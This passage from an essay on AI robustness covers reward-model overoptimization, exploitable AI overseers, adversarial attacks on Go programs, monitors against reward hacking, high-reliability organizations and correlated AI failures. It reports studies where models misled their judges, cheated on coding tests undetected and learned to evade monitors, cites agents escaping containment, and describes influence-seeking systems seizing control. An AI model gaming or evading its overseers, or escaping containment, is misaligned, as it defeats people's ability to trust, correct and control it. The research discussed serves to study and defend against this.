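Here d is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's outputs have moved from those of the original model. The coefficient α describes the early improvement, and β describes the damage that builds up as d grows. With best-of-n sampling, quality peaks at d = α / (2β). The next table uses invented coefficients, α = 1 and β = 0.25, and assumes that the overseer's score rises by 1.2 for each unit of d.

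| Answers to choose from (n) | Gain in overseer's score | Gain in true score |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 0.83 |
| 150 | 2.4 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 2.9 | 0.95 |
| 10,000 | 3.4 | 0.81 |
| 1 million | 4.3 | 0.38 |

A developer who saw only the middle column would keep going.

Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in true quality mainly to answers leaving the overseer's training distribution, because well-behaved random noise in the overseer's scores would make selection less efficient but true quality would still rise. For example, longer answers might always be better in the training data but stop being better beyond a certain length. Larger overseers had a smaller β, which the researchers interpret as greater robustness. In the best-of-n formula, halving β with α fixed doubles both the distance at which quality peaks and the gain at the peak.

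Developers can also retrain the overseer on fresh judgments as the main model changes. If they do this in k equal stages and the coefficients stay constant, the formula for reinforcement learning implies an extra gain of β × d × log k. But whoever supplies the fresh judgments must still be able to recognize a good answer.

More data helps too, though with quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, proved a limit on the gain in an idealized model of the problem:

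gain ≤ σ × √(2 × min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

K is the KL divergence that the developer allows, M is the number of comparisons in the data, σ is how much answers vary in true quality, and p is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. When the data are the limiting factor, doubling the limit requires raising the number of comparisons to roughly its fourth power, so a developer with 1,000 would need about a trillion. The proof assumes that each answer's quality is independent of the others', so a reward model that generalizes well might do better. But in experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, the best achievable gain closely followed the predicted curve. A plain logarithm fit almost as well, and it also implies that companies can't cheaply get a much better overseer by adding more data of the same kind.

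*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that overoptimization also occurs in methods that train a model directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports it with language models as judges. Larger judges delayed the decline and raised the peak, but every model trained against a judge that scored answers without reasoning first eventually exploited that judge severely.

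When the researchers read answers from models trained against judges that reasoned before scoring, they found that one model had learned to mislead its judge instead of helping users. It also misled the much larger judge that represented true quality. Reasoning had seemed to solve the problem because models trained this way did well with both judges. The misleading model's answers also beat Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time on the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, which used a different model as the judge. Under Gao and colleagues' method, this model would have counted as a success, because that method also uses a model to measure true quality.

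### FAR.AI's argument

FAR.AI, a nonprofit research institute, argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023) that weaknesses of this kind threaten most plans for aligning advanced AI. Nearly all of them use helper models to train or check a main system. If the main system can exploit its helpers, it may end up misaligned after training but appear aligned. FAR.AI worries less about a main system that is well aligned but exploitable, since a capable system might repair its own weaknesses.

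The risk depends on the main system's ability and incentive to exploit a helper. FAR.AI's ratings are subjective.

| Alignment method | Ability to exploit the helper | Incentive | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on a learned reward model | Medium | High | High |
| Scalable oversight | Medium | High | High |
| Imitation learning | Medium | Low | Low to medium |
| Imitative iterated distillation and amplification | High | Low | Medium |
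| Auditing tools | Low | Medium | Low to medium |

Scalable oversight uses AI to help people judge work that they couldn't judge alone, for example by having two models debate. It is meant to stop the main system from deceiving a person, but it fails if the system can deceive both the person and the assisting model. Imitation learning trains a system to copy human demonstrations, which gives it little incentive to deceive anyone, but its performance barely exceeds the human level. Iterated distillation and amplification is meant to exceed that level by letting a model consult copies of itself and then training a new model to imitate the combined result, but one copy's mistake could spread to the others.

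Auditing tools only inspect the main system, so training doesn't directly reward the system for fooling them. But if developers adjust an expensive model and try again whenever it fails an audit, the process starts to favor models that fool the tools. Suppose an audit catches a misaligned model 90% of the time. If developers make ten attempts without fixing the underlying problem, and the results are independent, the chance that a misaligned model passes at least once is 1 − 0.9^10, or about 65%.

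FAR.AI gave a 20% chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before transformative AI (AI that profoundly changes society), a 45% chance that they would solve it afterwards, and a 35% chance that they never would. "Solved" meant only that attackers could not in practice exploit systems to cause a catastrophe. By these odds, there is an 80% chance that developers will train the first transformative system using exploitable AI models to help train and check it.

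The 45% reflects an expectation that advanced AI will greatly increase both the money at stake and the speed of research. FAR.AI compares this with cryptography, where code breakers kept up with code makers for decades until some ciphers withstood every known practical attack. The 35% reflects the possibility that better AI will help attackers as much as defenders.

### The evidence from Go

Research on Go suggests that an overseer may not be safe just because it is much more capable than the system it oversees. Go is a good test because the best programs play far better than any human and learn by playing against an opponent that is trying to win. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available program. The adversary used less than 14% of KataGo's training compute and won more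 than 97% of games against a superhuman version, even though it was so weak at ordinary Go that amateurs could beat it. More search helped KataGo only partly, since the adversary still won 72% of games when KataGo searched ten million positions per move.

Several of the same researchers then tried to defend Go programs. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defenses:

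- KataGo's developer had added positions from known attacks to its training. The original adversary then never won, but retraining it with 8% of the compute spent on the defense raised its win rate to 92%.
- Nine alternating rounds of attack and defense produced a program that won nearly all its games against the adversaries it had trained against. A new adversary, trained with under 5% of the program's compute, won 81% of games.
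- A program with a different type of neural network lost 78% of games to an adversary adapted to it.

The defenses did make attacks harder. When the program from the nine rounds searched eight times as much before each move, the new adversary won only 4% of games, although the last adversary from those rounds still won 42% against a version that searched far more. Defending against any fixed attack also took little computing. In the alternating rounds, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing as learning to resist them, so Tseng and colleagues think a large enough collection of attacks might eventually produce a robust program.

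These results undermine the hope that superior ability is enough to protect an overseer. They are weaker evidence of how often real training will discover such weaknesses, because the adversaries trained specifically to beat one frozen opponent and could query its network as often as they liked. But a model that trains against a fixed reward model is in a similar position, since it receives a score for every answer it tries.

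### Training against a monitor

*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) studied overseers that penalize cheating during training. The researchers trained a small language model on programming problems with a flaw that let it pass the tests without solving them. Some overseers were language models that read the trained model's answers. Others were probes, which are small classifiers that read its internal activity. In most runs, the model still learned to cheat in ways the overseer missed.

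The researchers also simulated overseers that made purely random errors and were right only 70% or 90% of the time. These did as well as or better than real overseers with equal or higher accuracy. Random errors follow no pattern that a model could learn to exploit. With the 90% version, an honest attempt earned more expected points (about 1.25) than cheating (0.8). An overseer's accuracy before training is therefore a poor guide to how well it will work during training, just as accuracy on familiar data may not predict accuracy after a shift.

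Better design helped. More capable judges lost less accuracy during training, even though all the judges had similar scores beforehand. Honest work was rewarded more often on easier problems, and the share of unmonitored runs that ended in cheating fell from 100% to 60%. In a biography-writing task, an improved judge completely stopped the model from inventing facts, while a simpler judge had no effect. But strong penalties could teach a model to evade the overseer, and Wong and colleagues emphasize that no method fully prevented cheating without some loss of performance. They tested only a 4-billion-parameter model, and larger models might find subtler ways to evade an overseer.

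### Crowding and slow progress

This research might reduce existential risk because an overseer's errors can determine what a very capable system learns to pursue. Hendrycks imagines one AI that represents human values and another that tries to maximize the score the first gives it. If the first is hard enough to game, the second can score well only by serving those values.

Hendrycks and FAR.AI both accept that adversarial robustness as a whole is crowded, but most of the older work concerned tiny changes to images. An overseer has to check a model that can change its answers in any way and keeps adapting throughout training. FAR.AI considered realistic attacks on highly capable systems underexplored, and advised researchers to be selective about projects in the rest of the field. Crowding is therefore a good reason not to work on another image benchmark, but a weaker reason not to study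 overseers.

Slow progress is a more serious objection. In 2023 FAR.AI noted that one of the best methods guaranteed only 54.6% accuracy on images with changes too small for people to see. A 2012 network had reached 62% on unaltered images. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) reports that progress on popular robustness leaderboards has plateaued. *Position* (2025), a paper on defenses with mathematical guarantees, describes a cycle in which researchers break each defense and propose another.

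Results from language models are more encouraging. In *GPT-Red* (2026), an automated attacker and the models defending against it trained together, and the defenders' robustness on separate tests rose almost steadily. This is an early case of AI doing robustness research, as FAR.AI had expected. But the tests used malicious instructions hidden in a model's input, and a defender that resists them might still overrate bad answers when it serves as a judge.

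Slow progress makes an additional researcher less likely to succeed, but it also makes others less likely to solve the problem in time. If FAR.AI's 20% estimate is roughly right, success could bring a large benefit, but the chance of achieving nothing is also high.

### Tolerating flawed overseers

FAR.AI was most enthusiastic about designing alignment methods that still work when some of the models they use are exploitable. It compared this to computer security, where engineers fix flaws in programs but also limit what each program may do, so that one flaw can't compromise the whole system.

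*AutoDojo* (2026) supports this approach for AI agents that use tools. An attacker can always adapt to the latest detector of malicious text. The strongest defenses in the study restricted where an agent may get the information it acts on, so they didn't depend on recognizing the attack.

When an overseer provides a training signal, developers can limit how far the main model drifts from its original behavior, at some loss of performance. In Aouad and colleagues' bound, if data are plentiful, halving the allowed KL divergence lowers the maximum gain by about 29%. Limiting drift can't repair a bad signal, so *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, recommends combining it with better reward models. In the experiments with language-model judges, a penalty on drift did not prevent the exploitation.

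Developers can also use several different overseers, so that if one misses a bad answer, another may catch it. If three overseers each miss 10% of bad answers independently, all three miss only 1 in 1,000. If half of each one's misses are common to all three, they jointly miss about 5%, or 50 times as many. Shared weaknesses appeared in Wong and colleagues' experiments, where training a model lowered the accuracy of its own judge by 43% and that of three judges it had never encountered by 30% to 34%. Overseers that work in different ways, such as one that reads answers and one that examines internal activity, may share fewer weaknesses.

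Tolerating flaws looks like the better aim where developers can keep the overseer's results out of training or restrict the main system's actions directly. It still requires some trusted component, but less has to be robust, and that component may not have to avoid every error. FAR.AI points out that an overseer for a self-driving car could wrongly reward circling the block, as long as it never rewards crashing. Developers can correct the circling later, so research on overseers matters most for existential risk when it prevents high scores for irreversible behavior.

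### Whether companies already pay for better overseers

Critch's premise holds for errors that users notice. AI companies have strong reasons to improve their overseers, because models trained against bad overseers make bad products. Wong and colleagues list flattery and cheating on programming tasks among the problems that companies have found in their own models. The work on human feedback that dominated the companies' safety papers up to 2024 addresses the same need. Researchers at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also took part in the studies of reward models and judges described above.

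Companies have less incentive to fix flawed answers that look good to everyone who checks them. The model that misled its judges also did very well on a public benchmark, so a company that relied on such scores could have counted it as an improvement. People discovered the problem because they could read the answers and see that they were useless. If an AI system writes a long proof or designs a safety test for its successor, reviewers may be unable to tell whether the work is useless, and customers can't complain about a flaw they can't see. Companies are therefore least likely to finish the research on overseers for work that people cannot check themselves, even though they will pay for much of what leads up to it.

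## Making the organizations that operate AI robust

Detectors, overseers and limits on an agent's access only help if the people who run them respond well. The computer scientist Thomas Dietterich therefore proposed, in *Robust Artificial Intelligence and Robust Human Organizations* (2018), making the human organization robust together with its AI. He argued that where errors could be catastrophic, the two must together work as a high-reliability organization, one that runs hazardous technology for long periods with very few serious accidents. Critch, who complained that robustness researchers seldom think about society, called this a good step. In 2020 he noted that the paper had only eight citations and that little else seemed to exist on the robustness of institutions.

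### Whether accidents are normal

In his proposal, Dietterich takes a side in an old dispute about whether complex, hazardous technology can be run safely at all. The sociologist Charles Perrow developed his view after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A relief valve stuck open, and the instruments gave confusing and partly contradictory readings. The operators had trained for the faults they expected but not for this combination, and they acted on a mistaken picture of the reactor. Perrow concluded that "the system caused the accident, not the operators" (quoted in *High reliability organizations*, 2019).

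In *Normal Accidents* (1984), Perrow argued that accidents are inevitable in systems with two properties. The first is interactive complexity, where the parts can affect one another in ways nobody can fully foresee. The second is tight coupling, where trouble spreads before anyone can understand and stop it. Extra safeguards don't solve the problem, because they add parts and therefore interactions. Reorganizing doesn't solve it either. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) explains that, under Perrow's theory, centralizing an organization makes it simpler but couples it more tightly, while decentralizing it does the reverse.

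Todd La Porte, Gene Rochlin, Karlene Roberts and others answered with counterexamples. They studied aircraft carriers, air traffic control, nuclear power plants and electricity grids that had operated for years with very few serious accidents. These organizations seemed to avoid Perrow's dilemma by centralizing their goals and safety culture while letting people on the spot make decisions.

### Five attributes and an unfamiliar shortage

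Dietterich lists five attributes that Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld described in 1999. The earlier example of a hospital whose stock-keeping agent faces its first shortage shows how each could help in a situation nobody has seen before.

Preoccupation with failure means assuming that the system can fail in ways nobody has yet observed. Such failures are too rare to learn from directly, so people study every known failure and near miss, and treat a long period without either as a sign that they aren't looking hard enough. The hospital's staff would investigate a single delivery that appeared in the database but not on the shelf, long before a shortage made the discrepancy matter.

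Reluctance to simplify means keeping several explanations of an event open. Organizations do this by hiring people with unusual training, rotating jobs and holding frequent adversarial reviews. The familiar explanation is often wrong in a new situation, so the hospital should listen to both the pharmacist who blames the supplier and the engineer who suspects the agent.

Sensitivity to operations requires a small group that always knows in detail what the system is doing and keeps checking whether the system's known inputs explain its behavior. This is out-of-distribution detection done by people, who might notice, for example, that the agent had recorded deliveries on a day when no truck came.

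Commitment to resilience means practicing for surprises. Teams combine familiar procedures in new ways and quickly form groups to deal with problems that fall outside everyone's usual job. The hospital can't rehearse every shortage, but its staff can practice running the pharmacy without the agent.

Dietterich calls the remaining attribute under-specification of structures, and others call it deference to expertise. In an organization with this attribute, anyone can raise an alarm and halt operations. Reports of anomalies circulate throughout the organization instead of following a fixed path, because nobody knows in advance who will understand a new problem.

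These practices help people notice a distributional shift sooner and keep their options open until somebody understands it, and none of them requires people to predict the shift. Attention to near misses is especially relevant to existential risk, because nobody can learn from the accident itself.

### The same model in two organizations

Dietterich draws three lessons for AI:

- Developers should design AI to give the combined human-machine team these attributes. It should watch for anomalies in its own behavior, its surroundings and its human colleagues, combine diverse models in case one has a critical flaw, and know which problems to pass to which person.
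- Organizations should not use AI where the people around it can't achieve high reliability.
- AI should monitor the organization for overconfidence, complacency and reduced attention, and have the power to halt operations.

To illustrate the advice on where not to use AI, Dietterich takes results that South Wales Police published from 15 deployments of face recognition at public events. The system correctly identified 234 people with outstanding arrest warrants and raised 2,451 false alarms. The share of alarms that were false was

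2,451 / (234 + 2,451) = 91.3%.

The share of innocent people it flagged must have been far lower. If the cameras had scanned a hypothetical 50,000 faces at each event, about 0.3% of them would have set off false alarms. But wanted people are so rare in a crowd that most alarms are false even when the error rate is small, and police who want to avoid missing any of them have to accept more false alarms.

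The system raised an average of 179 alarms per event, few enough for a staffed control room to check. If a checker rejected 95% of the false alarms and wrongly rejected 5% of the correct ones, about 123 false alarms and 222 correct ones would remain, so 36% would be false. A second, independent check would lower that share to about 3%. Dietterich did not know the police's procedures, but thought that human checks, along with reviews of the warrant list and alarm patterns, could make the organization highly reliable.

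He contrasts this with a proposal to put face recognition in American police body cameras. An officer confronting someone who may be armed can't stop to double-check an alarm. The share of false alarms might be lower there, because it depends on what share of the people in view are wanted. Even if wanted people were ten times as common as in the Welsh crowds, about half the alarms would be false. The same model could therefore be acceptable in the control room and dangerous on the street, and its benchmark scores would not measure the difference.

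Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) generalize the point in *Unsafe at any AUC*. They argue that robustness and alignment scores measure properties of a component, whereas safety depends on the whole system of people, incentives and machines. They also reject concern about existential risk from future AI as a distraction from this work. But their argument about whole systems doesn't depend on that judgment, because people would also have to decide when to test, connect and shut down a far more capable model.

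The proposal has some precedent. According to Paul Scharre's *Army of None*, which Dietterich cites, the US Navy adopted high-reliability practices on its cruisers equipped with Aegis, an autonomous ship-defense system, after one of them, the Vincennes, accidentally shot down an Iranian airliner. Such practices don't make the technology itself more capable, but an organization that trusts its own procedures may be willing to use more dangerous technology.

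### Whether AI developers can copy the successes

*Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) criticizes both sides of the original dispute. The high-reliability researchers chose organizations with good safety records and then described their practices, which can't show that the practices caused the records. Suppose 100 organizations each have a 5% chance of a serious accident every year, whatever they do. After 20 years, about 36 will have had no accident, and anyone who studies only those 36 will find some habits they share. To test whether the habits matter, researchers would also have to study the other 64. *What do we really know about HROs* points out that the description "nearly error free" was also the researchers' own judgment.

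Perrow's evidence has a similar weakness. He admitted he might have inferred how complex and tightly coupled an industry was partly from how often it had accidents. His classification also predicts accidents poorly. He rated aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, but airliners rarely crash. Mining, which he rated relatively low, has historically been very dangerous.

Leveson and colleagues conclude that risk depends on the design of the particular system. Air traffic control is safe largely because its designers kept it loosely coupled, with separate sectors and enough distance between aircraft to correct a mistake in time. Isolating AI agents from one another and from outside networks would be a comparable measure, because it would keep a mistake in one place from spreading quickly. This may protect people better than relying on their vigilance.

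The organizations in the high-reliability studies also had advantages that AI developers lack. They understood almost every technical aspect of their work, and their technology changed slowly. By 2009, air traffic control had stayed essentially the same for 30 years, and aircraft carrier landings had changed in major ways only a few times in nearly 75 years. In peacetime, a carrier can also cancel flights in bad weather without serious consequences. AI developers release new models only months apart, can't fully explain how they work, and may lose customers if they wait.

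The organizations earned their records in conditions that seldom changed much, so their records are weak evidence of how well they would handle a large distributional shift. Their practices are more likely to suit a hospital or grid operator that introduces AI slowly than a laboratory that builds it. But laboratories need these practices most, because they are usually the first to run a new and more dangerous model.

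### An AI with the power to halt operations

On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can abort a landing. Leveson and colleagues explain that this works because the aircraft returns to a nearly empty sky, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. At a busy airport, a pilot who breaks off a landing may come too close to an aircraft taking off on a crossing runway. An AI that halted surgery or shut down part of an electricity grid could also replace one danger with another, as the Cruise robotaxi did by pulling over.

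Automatic safeguards can intervene when nothing is wrong. Boeing first designed the 737 MAX's MCAS software to act only in the rare case that the nose was pitched steeply upward, but later expanded its authority and let it rely on a single sensor. In both fatal crashes, MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty data, and the pilots could not override it in time. Kroll and colleagues describe a faulty update to security software that stopped a large fraction of the world's computers, disrupting transport and financial markets.

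The arithmetic for the police also applies to an AI that monitors people for complacency. Suppose a team is dangerously complacent on one shift in 1,000, and the monitor detects 99% of those shifts but also flags 1% of the others. In 1,000 shifts, it would halt work about 11 times, and about 10 of those halts (91%) would be mistakes. Managers would probably take away its authority to halt work. They could instead have a person confirm each halt, but Kroll and colleagues warn that people who merely back up automation become complacent and lose track of the situation.

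The power to halt an AI system is safest where stopping the system harms nobody. This is true of many tests of AI agents. For example, if someone cuts off an agent's internet access during a hacking exercise, usually only the test result is lost.

### Drift at AI laboratories

A good safety record can make an organization less safe. Williams and Yampolskiy describe an attempt to use this idea to reconcile Perrow with his critics. An organization may be highly reliable at first, but success makes people complacent, and their daily practice gradually departs from the written procedures. This does little harm until an emergency requires close coordination, which they are no longer prepared for.

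The sociologist Diane Vaughan called a related process the normalization of deviance in a study of the space shuttle Challenger, which broke apart 73 seconds after launch in 1986. Engineers had observed erosion of the O-rings, the seals in the shuttle's boosters, on earlier flights. Each safe flight made the erosion seem more acceptable, until engineers who opposed launching in freezing weather had to prove it was unsafe. Managers also trusted a second O-ring to work if the first failed, but the failure of the first caused the second to fail too. The diverse models that Dietterich suggests combining could also fail together if they share weaknesses.

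*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Kimpton and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI laboratories are vulnerable to the same process because of competitive pressure, false assurance from earlier releases, safety findings that don't reach decision-makers, and weak independent oversight. Even 30 releases without a disaster couldn't rule out a nearly 10% chance of disaster per release. The paper also cites a July 2026 incident in which agents that OpenAI was evaluating escaped containment and compromised another organization's production systems.

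They concede that this evidence is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it, because companies that are learning under difficult conditions could also lose safety researchers and change their safety policies. They propose a partial test based on successive versions of a company's policies. The changes should follow new safety information if the company is learning, or competitors' actions if it is drifting.

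Allowing staff to object wouldn't be enough to prevent drift, since engineers did object to the Challenger launch. Kroll and colleagues report that appointing a devil's advocate has limited effect when colleagues see the dissent as a formality. They think an organization has to agree beforehand which concerns will be decisive, because otherwise people will reargue each one under pressure.

### What researchers have measured

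*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored the published safety policies of 12 AI developers, and 8 of them received 10% or less for risk culture. Microsoft received 75% for encouraging staff to speak up, with reporting channels that allow anonymity and protect staff from retaliation, while 8 developers received 10% or less. These scores measure written commitments, so a company's daily practice could be better or worse.

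Other work proposes practices for laboratories and the companies that use their models. *The safety failures we are not instrumenting* (2026) recommends easy reporting of near misses, protected ways to escalate concerns, and routines for turning reports into new evaluations. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) translates high-reliability principles into rules for researchers, such as specific documentation and adversarial testing.

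Some engineers apply the five attributes to teams made up only of AI agents. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) suggest that coding agents should run code before committing a change, debate its critical parts, and be able to disobey a lead agent's unsafe instructions. They count a principle as constructive if it raises average performance over a baseline, but they report no such comparison. An average could also hide a rare disaster. To apply the attribute of preoccupation with failure, they suggest giving the highest reward for a program that works as a whole and reducing or skipping rewards for individual steps. This is an odd way to apply it, because an agent trained this way might learn little from near misses in runs that ended well.

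*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that combines several agents' answers by consensus, and reports an 80% reduction in cost. It presents the consensus as deference to expertise, although a vote can overrule the one agent that understands an unfamiliar problem. The lower cost is also not evidence that serious accidents are less frequent.

Vaid's experiments, in which agents copied a teammate's cheating, come closer to measuring the normalization of deviance. Researchers could use a similar design to test the attributes, for instance by comparing teams in which any agent can stop the work with teams in which none can. To test the attributes in laboratories, researchers would need to compare the rates of accidents and near misses before and after a change in practice, but companies have little reason to publish those records.

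## Society as a system facing conditions it was not built for

Even if every hospital and laboratory ran its own AI well, they could still face changes that none of them controls. Critch rated OOD robustness higher as a subject to learn from than as one to contribute to, because learning about it helps him think about society as a whole. Society receives changing inputs from its environment and creates many of the changes itself, and he wants humanity's existence to be robust to them. He doubts that most researchers in the field think about it this way, but sees nothing to stop a newcomer from doing so.

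### A million operations

Critch uses a short calculation to show how reliable the parts of a society would have to be. Suppose people and AI systems perform some operation a million times, and a single failure could mean extinction. If each operation is safe with probability p, being 55% sure that all of them are safe requires

p^1,000,000 = 0.55, so p = 0.55^(1/1,000,000) ≈ 0.9999994.

Each operation has to be about 99.99994% safe, which allows about six failures in ten million. Critch adds that this is an average on a log scale, so some operations can be less safe than others as long as their probabilities of being safe multiply to 0.55. If one is only 60% safe, the others have to be about seven times less likely to fail.

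Testing alone could hardly establish such a low failure rate. To be 95% confident of it, testers would need about five million trials without a failure, five times the number of operations they want to certify, and conditions would have to stay the same throughout.

Multiplying the probabilities assumes that failures are independent. The next table keeps every operation at 99.99994% and changes only how the failures are related.

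| Relation between failures | Chance that all million operations are safe |
|---|---|
| At most one operation ever fails | 40% |
| Failures are independent | 55% |
| Either all operations fail or none does | 99.99994% |

When systems fail together, the same expected number of failures is concentrated in fewer events, so a period with no failures is more likely. This is an advantage if any single failure would be fatal, but not if society can survive scattered failures but not simultaneous ones. Suppose 1,000 AI systems run essential services, each fails on 1% of days, and society can cope with up to 99 failures a day. If the systems fail independently, the chance of 100 or more failures on a given day is below 1 in 10^60. If they always fail together, all 1,000 fail on 1% of days.

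Critch extends the argument to harm that accumulates, such as pollution. To keep the total from a million operations below 100 units, each must cause less than 0.0001 units on average, whether or not the harms are related. (His post says 0.00001, which is ten times stricter than necessary.) Someone testing one operation at a time would probably see nothing wrong with 0.001 units of harm, but a million such operations would cause ten times the limit.

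### What counts as training in a society

To apply ideas about distributional shift to a society, one has to decide what corresponds to the parts of machine learning.

| Machine learning | Possible counterpart in a society | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | The conditions in which people built their institutions | There is only one history, with no held-out test set |
| Loss | Lost votes, lost profits, deaths, protests | People disagree about what counts as a loss, and how much |
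| Deployment | The use of those institutions today | People keep rebuilding institutions while using them |
| Retraining | Elections, new laws, court rulings, bankruptcies | Those who would lose from a correction can block it |

For example, a pension system designed for four workers per retiree undergoes a distributional shift when there are only two, and each worker's contribution has to double. The system may have helped cause the shift, since people who can count on a pension have less need for children to support them in old age.

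Societies adapt slowly to new conditions. If a legislature revises a law every four years, an AI agent that makes 100 decisions a day makes about 146,000 between revisions.

### Models that change the conditions they face

The pension example has a formal counterpart. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, studied models whose predictions influence what they predict. A bank that considers a borrower risky charges a higher interest rate, for instance, which makes the borrower more likely to default. If Q(f) is the distribution that results from using model f, the quantity to keep low is

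L(f, Q(f)),

which Perdomo and colleagues call performative risk. Changing the model now changes both the predictions and the conditions for judging them.

Developers usually respond to such shifts by retraining. They find the model with the lowest loss under the conditions that the current model produced, deploy it, and repeat. If this process converges, the result is a stable model, meaning one that has the lowest loss under the conditions it creates. A different model might still have a lower loss under the conditions that it would create.

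One of Perdomo and colleagues' examples, applied to a lender with invented numbers, shows the difference. The lender has two equally large groups of borrowers. At neutral interest rates, 70% of one group and 30% of the other would default. Every 10 percentage points the lender's forecast is above 50% adds 2.5 points to the actual default rate, and every 10 points below 50% subtracts 2.5.

| Model | Forecast for the riskier group | Defaults that follow | Average squared error |
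|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70% | 75% | 0.190 |
| After one retraining | 75% | 76.3% | 0.181 |
| Stable | 76.7% | 76.7% | 0.179 |
| Lowest possible error | 90% | 80% | 0.170 |

The forecasts for the safer group mirror these, falling to 10% in the last row. The model in that row has the lowest error, even though its forecasts are wrong on average, because it pushes the two groups further apart, which makes their behavior easier to predict. Forecasting 50% for everyone would keep the riskier group's defaults at 70% but give an error of 0.25, the highest in the example. A lender who only minimizes prediction error therefore makes risky borrowers worse off.

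Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining settles down if

ε < γ / β.

Here ε limits how far conditions move when the model changes by a given amount, γ is how strongly the loss function curves around its minimum, and β is how quickly its slope can change. If the reaction is stronger than this limit, retraining can alternate between the same forecasts forever. For example, if a navigation app forecasts an empty road, everyone takes that road and jams it. The retrained app then forecasts a jam, everyone stays away, and the road is empty again. Retraining more often only speeds up the cycle, whereas permanently forecasting a 50% chance of a jam would have a quarter of the squared error.

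As AI systems gain influence over prices, news and policy, people are likely to react more strongly to each change in a model, so correcting mistakes after release may become less reliable. The theorem only partly supports this claim about society, because it covers a single decision-maker and assumes that the same model always produces the same conditions. People remember what happened last time, so they may react differently to the same model.

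A stable result is also not necessarily a good one. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that forecasts can match the outcomes they help cause and still explain none of the variation between cases. According to *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026), a company with enough influence can use its predictions to steer people toward outcomes that are more profitable for it. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) therefore objects to any search for an equilibrium and instead recommends that institutions stay continuously involved.

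### Failures that spread between systems

*What failure looks like* (Christiano, 2019) describes a catastrophe made of many connected distributional shifts. A war, natural disaster or cyberattack makes a few automated systems fail. Their failures change conditions for other systems, which move further from their training distribution and start failing too. Frightened people also behave in unusual ways as familiar incentives break down. Society depends so heavily on automation that it can't recover.

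The size of such a cascade depends on how many further failures each failure causes. If that number is r on average and below 1, one initial failure leads to

1 / (1 − r)

failures in total. When r is 0.9, the total is 10, and lowering r to 0.8 cuts it to 5. If r is 1 or more, the cascade may continue until few working systems are left. Ordinary OOD robustness could therefore be worth much more to society than to the company that pays for it, since the company mainly cares about its own system and not about the nine failures that follow. This is a gap in Critch's expectation that companies will do the work anyway.

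However, Christiano also expects training to produce some systems that seek influence and behave well only as long as this serves them. Once a catastrophe is under way, they would gain more by taking control than by cooperating, so making them more competent in unfamiliar conditions would be harmful, and only goal robustness would help. He also warns that if people are good at stopping small failures early, they may never see a medium-sized one that would alarm them into acting.

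Researchers can partly measure how likely AI systems are to fail together. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how 71 models on one leaderboard answered 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. Among 349 models on another leaderboard, the figures were 42% and 13%. More accurate models agreed more often when both were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

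Kim and colleagues also simulated employers who each interview the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked applicants at random, only 0.3% of applicants (0.75^20) would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen language model, about 20% got none. Some of this difference is harmless, because competent employers would also agree that some applicants are unsuitable.

A similar problem affects *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), which reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. It measures error as the forecast minus the outcome, so an unexpected event gives all forecasters an error in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common.

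*The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) reanalyzed the two leaderboards, allowing for some questions being harder than others. Most of the extra agreement disappeared, and some of it turned slightly negative. But this correction can also hide a real similarity. When the researchers analyzed OpenAI's models alone, the models seemed unrelated, because their common mistakes counted as evidence that the questions were hard. The similarity appeared only after the researchers added more varied models. For the leaderboard with 71 models, they can't tell whether the extra agreement came from hard questions or real similarity.

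Their result matters more for choosing a remedy than for judging the danger. A situation that is hard for every model can start a cascade as easily as one that exposes a flaw in shared training data. But using models from several developers protects only against weaknesses the models don't share, so it doesn't help when a situation is hard for all of them. Companies may not diversify even when it would help. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) describes a 2021 result by Kleinberg and Raghavan, who showed that a shared scoring rule can look best to each decision-maker and still leave society worse off than independent, less accurate judgments would.

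### Competition that continues whoever takes part

In a cascade, society fails because its parts are too fragile. Critch has also described the opposite problem, a harmful process that is too robust. His 2021 post *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* illustrates this robustness with a harmless example, a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and the straggler catches up. It hardly matters who leads. Persuading the whole group to go elsewhere can be easier than persuading one member.

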